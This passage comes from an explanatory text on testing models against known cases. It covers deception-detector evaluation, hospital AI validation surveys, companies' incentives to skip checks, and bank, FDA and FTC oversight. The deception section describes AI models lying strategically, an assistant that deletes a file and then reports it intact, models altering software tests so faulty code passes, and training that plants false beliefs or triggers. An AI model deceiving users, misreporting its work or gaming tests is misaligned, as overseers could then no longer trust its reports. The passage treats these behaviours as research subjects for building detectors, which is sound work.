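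An easy test can still be informative when a tool fails it. Suppose 95% of the tools that work on natural structures would find a planted one, and so would 60% of the tools that don't. A working tool is then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (0.95/0.60), but a faulty tool is 8 times as likely to fail as a working one (0.40/0.05). This is why the autoencoders' failures on artificial data are more informative than TopK's near-perfect result. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data, in which concepts tend to occur together, would be harder. That is plausible, though natural activations might have structure that makes them easier to decompose than random directions.

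Another reply is to make the planted cases more realistic and see how much the results worsen. When Korznikov and colleagues made some planted entries much rarer than others, TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43%.

Researchers can sometimes test natural structures directly. Plunkett and colleagues did so with 100 new decision-makers whose preferences they had not planted. They estimated the models' natural weights from the models' choices and compared those weights with the models' reports. As the table above shows, the correlations were slightly lower than for planted weights, and training narrowed the gap.

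Natural weights are easier to guess. If a model chooses large apartments for a character because most people like space, it can use the same general knowledge to report that floor area matters. It can't guess random planted weights this way, so the planted test is less realistic but better at ruling out guessing. The two results together are more convincing than either alone.

### Why a known lie is hard to obtain

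Some researchers are developing deception detectors. These are often probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate the probability that its answer is deceptive. To test a detector, researchers need answers they know are deceptive and answers they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable examples of deception.

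Strategic deception, the kind of interest here, means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement isn't enough, because the model may be mistaken, and neither is a misleading habit. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play may deceive its owner without having any idea of what the owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise just be responding to the name.

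Telling a model to lie doesn't solve the problem, because the model may treat the instruction as a request for fiction. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and calm face before assuring the President that the documents were safe. MASK would count this reply as dishonest, although a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

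The design used for the printer reports shows what is missing. A tester would want all four combinations in this table.

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A character tells the truth | A character lies |
| Ordinary conversation | An honest answer | A real attempt to deceive |

If the test contains only fictional characters who lie and honest answers, a detector that merely recognises fiction will get everything right. Adding characters who tell the truth would show this mistake. But testers still need examples of real attempts to deceive to find out whether a detector catches them, and these are the hardest examples to produce.

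A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but it almost always gave up its role in the MASK scenes when told to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was honest, although a tester who knew only that the claim was false would label it a lie.

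One way to distinguish an intention to deceive from a habit of making a false statement is to change what the user knows. If researchers tell a model that the user already knows the truth, the false statement can no longer deceive that user, so a model trying to deceive should change its answer. A model with a fixed habit would probably repeat the statement. But the new information might also lead the model to treat the scene as fiction, so this comparison can be hard to interpret.

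### Other ways to label a lie

An easier target is any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. Such statements are much more common than strategic deception, and a detector for them could also catch deliberate lies. But the tester must still establish what the model believes. For example, training a model to give a wrong answer after a trigger may teach it to say something false, or to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

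Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such statements sound for the models of 2025. However, every answer labeled a lie would then come with written evidence. A detector might respond to the words about deceiving and miss lies that have no written plan, and those lies would be labeled honest.

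Another proposal is to plant a false belief by training a model on invented documents that treat it as fact. The tester could then train the model to deny the belief and would know that its denials were lies. But Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of planting doesn't always work, especially when the belief is implausible. Once the model has learned to hide the belief, the tester can't find out whether the planting worked by questioning it. A better choice is a belief that affects other behaviour. For instance, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender and to hide this belief, which still affected the models' other answers.

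Testers can get similar evidence from models that take actions. If a programming assistant deletes a file and then tells its user that the file is intact, the tester has a record that contradicts the statement. The assistant might still have made a mistake, or it might have learned to report success whatever happened. Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never engaged in strategic deception in natural settings.

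A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could yet check, and a developer would want evidence before stopping a model's release because of a detector's alarm. In the meantime, they suggest that a more practical target may be specific behaviour that testers can define without settling what a model intends, such as changing a software test so that faulty code passes.

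## Why do companies often skip the check?

Some companies have good reasons not to test a model on known cases, while others lack the answers, the money or the incentive. Few companies publish what they tested, so nobody knows how often they skip the check. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, which answer questions about it in a yearly survey.

### What hospitals report

In 2023, 2,425 hospitals replied to the American Hospital Association's information technology survey. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an analysis of the replies in *Health Affairs* in 2025. The University of Minnesota reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to MedTech Dive.

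These figures seem to imply that 39% of the hospitals with models never checked the models' accuracy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief based on the same survey and the next year's, gives more detail. Its percentages are also shares of the hospitals that used models.

| What hospitals evaluated | All or most models, 2023 | Some or few models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
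|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after installation | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Nong's study probably counted only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. Its 44% for bias equals the share of hospitals that did so in 2023, and its 61% for accuracy is close to the corresponding share, 63%. Many of the other 39% had evaluated a few of their models for accuracy.

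The last column is more worrying than the headline figures. The three accuracy figures for 2024 add up to 97%, which suggests that only about 3% of hospitals knew they had checked nothing. Five times as many didn't know whether anyone had tested the models. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the results of any tests probably have little influence on how staff use the models.

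The survey also doesn't show what hospitals mean by accuracy. A hospital could truthfully report an accuracy check after comparing the cost-based care score with its own bills, but that comparison could not reveal the gap between cost and need. The share of hospitals that compared their models with independent answers is therefore unknown, and probably well below 82%. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and nobody verified their answers.

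According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that built their own models reported local checks more often than those that used models from their health records supplier. This difference matters because 80% of hospitals with models in 2024 used some from their records supplier. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a health system also reported local checks more often.

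A hospital might skip the check because it assumes a regulator has already done it. But in 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that many AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no published clinical validation data. The makers may have tested these devices without publishing the results, but a buyer can't rely on results it can't read.

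### How standards slip during a project

A company may skip the check without ever deciding to. Passi and Barocas (2019) did 18 months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. The team kept changing what its model would predict as members learned which data existed and which outcomes were easy to predict. In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, to learn what drives such changes.

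The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and six of them worked only in universities. The interviews can therefore show how people make these decisions but not how common each decision is.

The data scientists weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources needed to build and maintain the model, and how easily it could move to other institutions. They applied some of these standards more strictly than others. One would go ahead with a project only if the AUROC reached 0.7, but several accepted a less valid measure when it saved work. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists are stricter about predictive performance because they can reduce it to a single number, whereas validity depends on several kinds of evidence.

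One researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose heart disease as the outcome. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new outcome, so a better score might have meant only that the new outcome was easier to predict. The researcher was demonstrating a new prediction method and would have worried more about this in a clinic.

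Another interviewee, a data scientist, measured student engagement by combining several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted the combined measure when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the data scientist went back to a single outcome they considered "hard data". That choice may have been practical, but it removed the measure best able to show that a feature had failed.

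At a large education company, the director of a data science team considered an essay-scoring model with several outputs, which might have measured writing better. The team chose a single output because the more complicated version made the software less reliable. Each of these compromises is easy to defend, and the people who made them often acknowledged the drawbacks. But once the target has changed, a good held-out score means that the model predicts the new target well, and the model may still be named after the old one.

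### The checks people did make

The interviewees had considered validity. The essay-scoring director printed out essays and asked former teachers why each had received its label. A data scientist working on animal diseases went through clinical notes with a vet to find animals that the team's definition had misclassified. They revised the definition 20 to 30 times and stopped when about 10% of the labels were still wrong.

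The vet's judgements were close to known cases because the vet read the notes rather than applying the definition. However, the team used them to test only the training labels. A model trained on good labels can still use a shortcut, so the team would also need to run the finished model on such cases.

An easier check compares the number of patients whose records contain a diagnosis code with the expected number. If a disease should affect 100 patients in a hospital's records and the codes identify 400, something is wrong. But codes that miss 30 of the 100 and wrongly include 30 healthy people still give the expected total. The scanner model discussed earlier also got the total number of pneumonia cases right because its errors cancelled out.

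The most elaborate example concerned "academic work ethic". An interviewee predicted students' grades from their scores on standardised tests and defined work ethic as the difference:

work ethic = actual average grade − average grade predicted from test scores.

A student whose test scores predict an average of 3.0 but who earns a 3.4 gets a value of +0.4. While teaching first-year students, the interviewee noticed that those with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also matched which students stayed at college and graduated.

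This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's way of validating a test of anxiety, because the evidence came from facts that were not in the formula. But some of that evidence fits more than one reading of the measure. Illness or a long commute could lower a student's grades without affecting their test scores, and also make them leave college. Copying is better evidence against illness, but students short of time may copy too. The interviewee could have tested the measure on hard-working students with long commutes.

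### Answers that come late or not at all

A company that builds a model to predict patients' ten-year risk of heart disease must wait ten years to test it fully on today's patients. It can use old records instead, but these describe the patients and treatments of a decade ago. By the time the outcomes for today's patients are known, the company will probably have replaced the model.

Companies sometimes can't run the check because they never learn the right answers for some cases. One interviewee built a model to find people with coeliac disease among patients at a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. The interviewee then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, so nobody knew how many of the others had the disease. The team looked for a way around this, found none and abandoned the project. The flaw didn't affect the model's score,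 so only someone who compared the patients in the data with those in the clinic would have noticed it.

Even when a company can get independent answers, collecting them may take a lot of time. As explained earlier, a tester needs 299 successes in a row to put an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate. If three specialists each spend ten minutes on every case, they will spend about 150 hours in total. A held-out test avoids this work because it uses labels the company already has.

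An interviewee at an online tutoring company wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but only a small share of schools supplied reading-test scores. The interviewee didn't want more testing because it would take time away from lessons. Instead, the team trained a network to predict reading scores from pupils' performance in an early lesson, checked its predictions against the scores they had, and used the predictions for all the other pupils. Guerdan and colleagues call this bridging. It is a sensible way to use a few hard-to-get scores, provided that the schools with scores resemble the rest.

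Cost is a weaker reason for skipping a small test that only has to rule out a competing interpretation of a model's numbers. The test of the printer model used four faults and eight reports, and a company that can afford to build a model can usually afford a test of that size.

### Numbers that take the place of a check

A company that already has a good score may see no need for another test. The essay-scoring director had started with quadratic weighted kappa, the most popular measure of accuracy for such tools, which penalises each error in proportion to the square of its size. The model that did well on this measure almost never gave the top mark of six, and some students rewrote an essay as many as 60 times trying to get it.

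The penalty helps explain this. Suppose teachers give some essays a five 60% of the time and a six 40% of the time. For these essays, the average squared error is 0.4 if the model always predicts a five and 0.6 if it always predicts a six. The model does better by never predicting a six, like the weather models that improve their scores by blurring storms. The team could have found the problem before students did by running the model on a few essays that teachers agreed deserved a six. The team later switched to a measure that gave students some chance of a perfect mark.

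Companies may also rely on business results instead of a check. For example, a company might judge a customer service program by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human employee. If the share rises from 60% to 75%, the program may be solving more problems, or more customers may be giving up. The company could find out which by sending the program 20 test problems with known solutions and counting how many it solves.

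### Who pays when a model is wrong?

Companies that buy models face a further obstacle, because the supplier may keep the code, training data and method secret. This makes it harder to list other things the model's numbers could mean, or to tell whether a test case was in the training data. Buyers can still run some tests. For example, a hospital that can run a model on its own X-rays can compare the results across scanners without knowing how the model works.

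The supplier could run the tests itself, but it might plausibly skip them because a failure could delay a sale. The evidence for this is indirect, since a company that avoided a test for this reason would be unlikely to say so. The coeliac project shows that a careful check can end a project, but not that anyone avoids checks to prevent that.

A simple calculation shows when the incentive would matter. Let f be the probability that a model has a serious fault, c the cost of a test that would certainly find it, L the cost of the delay and repair, and H the harm if people use the faulty model. Let s be the share of that harm that falls on the company deciding whether to test. Without the test, the company's expected cost is fsH. With it, the expected cost is c + fL. Testing therefore saves the company money if

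sH > L + c/f.

Suppose f is 0.2, the test costs $50,000, a delay costs $500,000 and the harm would be $5 million. The right side is then $750,000, so testing pays if the company bears more than 15% of the harm. A hospital that built the model for its own use and bears all the harm should test it. A supplier that bears 10% saves money by not testing, even though the test would prevent much more harm than it costs.

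The hospital survey fits this calculation, since hospitals that built their own models checked them more often. But those hospitals also tend to have more data scientists, which alone could explain the pattern. The calculation also leaves out the supplier's reputation, which may be worth more than any single sale.

### What buyers find when they check

Over 11 months, Lebovitz and colleagues observed managers at a leading health care organisation as they tested five AI tools before deciding whether to use them. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that every tool came with a promise of impressive results, but several did extremely poorly in the trials.

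The advertised figures could have been correct for the developers' own labels and patients and still have been a poor guide to results at this organisation. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore advise buyers to find out what the developers treated as ground truth. One of their examples is a tool for picking out the best job candidates, which is trained on past candidates labelled as good or not good. A buyer should ask who decided which candidates were good. If the labels record whom managers hired, the tool predicts managers' choices, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

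This evidence comes from one organisation and five tools, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI tools disappoint their buyers. But it shows that a trial on a buyer's own cases can reveal problems that the sales material doesn't.

Advertisers can check their estimates against even better answers, because they can decide at random who sees an advertisement. Brett Gordon and colleagues did for Facebook campaigns what LaLonde had done for job training, estimating the effects with methods that don't need randomisation and comparing the estimates with experimental results. The estimates were often badly wrong and usually overstated the advertising's effect.

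In an invented example, Facebook's system shows an advertisement for running shoes mostly to people who seem likely to buy them. Of the people who see it, 4% buy the shoes, compared with 1% of everyone else, so the advertisement appears to have quadrupled sales. The company then runs an experiment in which it withholds the advertisement from a random half of the people the system has chosen, and 3.6% of that half buy the shoes anyway. The true effect is therefore 0.4 percentage points, not the 3 points suggested by the first comparison. Statistical adjustment can correct this error only to the extent that the records include what made the chosen people more likely to buy.

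An advertiser that relies on the first comparison could spend far too much for years without noticing, since the sales figures would keep appearing to confirm it.

### When is it reasonable to skip the check?

The interviewee at the tutoring company accepted an imperfect measure because "this isn't high stakes", and would have applied a stricter standard to university admissions. That is a good argument when each mistake does little harm, someone will notice it, and the company can reverse it. If the tutoring company wrongly concludes that a new lesson is easier to read, it can change the lesson again.

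The argument depends on the model being used only for its original purpose. A school might later use the same estimates to decide which pupils need a reading specialist, and a child could miss a year of help because of a wrong estimate. Small mistakes can also add up. An error that wastes ten cents' worth of each customer's time costs a million dollars across ten million customers.

A live experiment can make a known-case test unnecessary for a particular decision. Suppose a hospital switches sepsis alerts on for a random half of its wards and finds that fewer patients die in those wards. It has evidence that the alerts help, whether the score predicts sepsis or merely repeats doctors' suspicions. The experiment is enough only if it measures the outcome that matters and the hospital keeps using the same model in the same way.

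The experiment must also be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

people, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 75,000 patients in each group, and more if the hospital randomises wards instead of patients. A large website can get that many visitors in an afternoon, but a hospital might need years. Known cases are therefore most valuable where experiments are slow, and a hospital could use them to reject a poor model before exposing any patients to it.

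Another defence of skipping the check is that a tool only has to be fit for its purpose. Guerdan and colleagues are sympathetic to this. They argue that researchers should help data scientists improve their improvised methods instead of expecting them to plan every measure in advance, since the data needed to do so often don't exist. One interviewee had built a model that highlights the relevant parts of a medical record, and tested it by measuring whether it saved clinicians time. If saving time is the purpose, this tests it directly and doesn't require a theory of relevance.

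But people have to state the purpose fully. Clinicians could also save time by overlooking something important that the model didn't highlight, so the test should include records that the tester knows contain a crucial detail. The defence also fails when people use the number for something else. A "work ethic" score may predict who will leave college well enough for advisers to offer help, but that would not justify telling an employer that a student is lazy.

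### American banks and drug makers

Regulators can change these incentives by requiring evidence or by making companies bear more of the harm. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance to American banks on testing models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

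According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new version keeps the three parts of validation but describes each more briefly. Banks should examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it while it is in use. Comparing outputs with outcomes is the closest of the three to a known-case test. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the recorded outcome is very nearly what the model is meant to predict, although a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

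The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers. A bank that can't see a supplier's code should still learn how the supplier designed the model and what data it used, and should keep comparing the model's outputs with outcomes. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

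The text suggests using measures of interpretability or comparison with other models when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. Both are weaker checks than they seem, because some saliency maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network they were supposed to explain, and two models can agree because they share a flaw.

The guidance also has little force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says regulators will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank may do much less for models it considers unimportant. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks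 use these systems.

Examiners may demand more than the text requires. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had begun asking banks to explain how they use AI in areas such as lending. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and relying on existing rules, including those on model risk.

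In January 2025, the FDA proposed a more detailed approach for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), sets out seven steps for establishing whether a model's output is credible in a particular "context of use", taking account of the risk the model poses. This resembles the advice to write down a claim before choosing cases, because a model can be credible for one use and not for another.

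The draft covers decisions about drugs and biological products, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital's use of a sepsis score. In June 2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed the January 2025 draft and no final version. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

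### The Workado case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, can act after a company has made a claim it can't support. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the complaint described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model was trained to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing texts. Its accuracy on non-academic text written by AI was about 53%, according to the complaint.

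An FTC official said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on what the 53% measures. If the test used only AI-written texts, 53% is the true-positive rate, and the program's results on human writing matter just as much. If it correctly recognised 98% of human texts, Youden's J would be 0.53 + 0.98 − 1, or 0.51, far better than a coin toss, but if it recognised only 47%, J would be zero, the same as a coin toss. The FTC describes the 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content. If that content included equal numbers of human and AI texts, the comparison with a coin toss is about right. On either reading, 98% was a bad description of the product's accuracy.

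High costs or a long wait for the correct answers can't explain this failure. A tester can generate marketing texts with a chatbot in minutes and find human-written ones published before chatbots existed. A hundred of each would have been enough to show that the program was far less than 98% accurate on such texts.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. Breaking a final order can cost a company up to $53,088 per violation.

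The order covers what Workado says about its products and doesn't forbid the company from selling an untested one. Workado can comply by testing its detector on the kinds of text its customers submit, or by no longer advertising the detector's accuracy.
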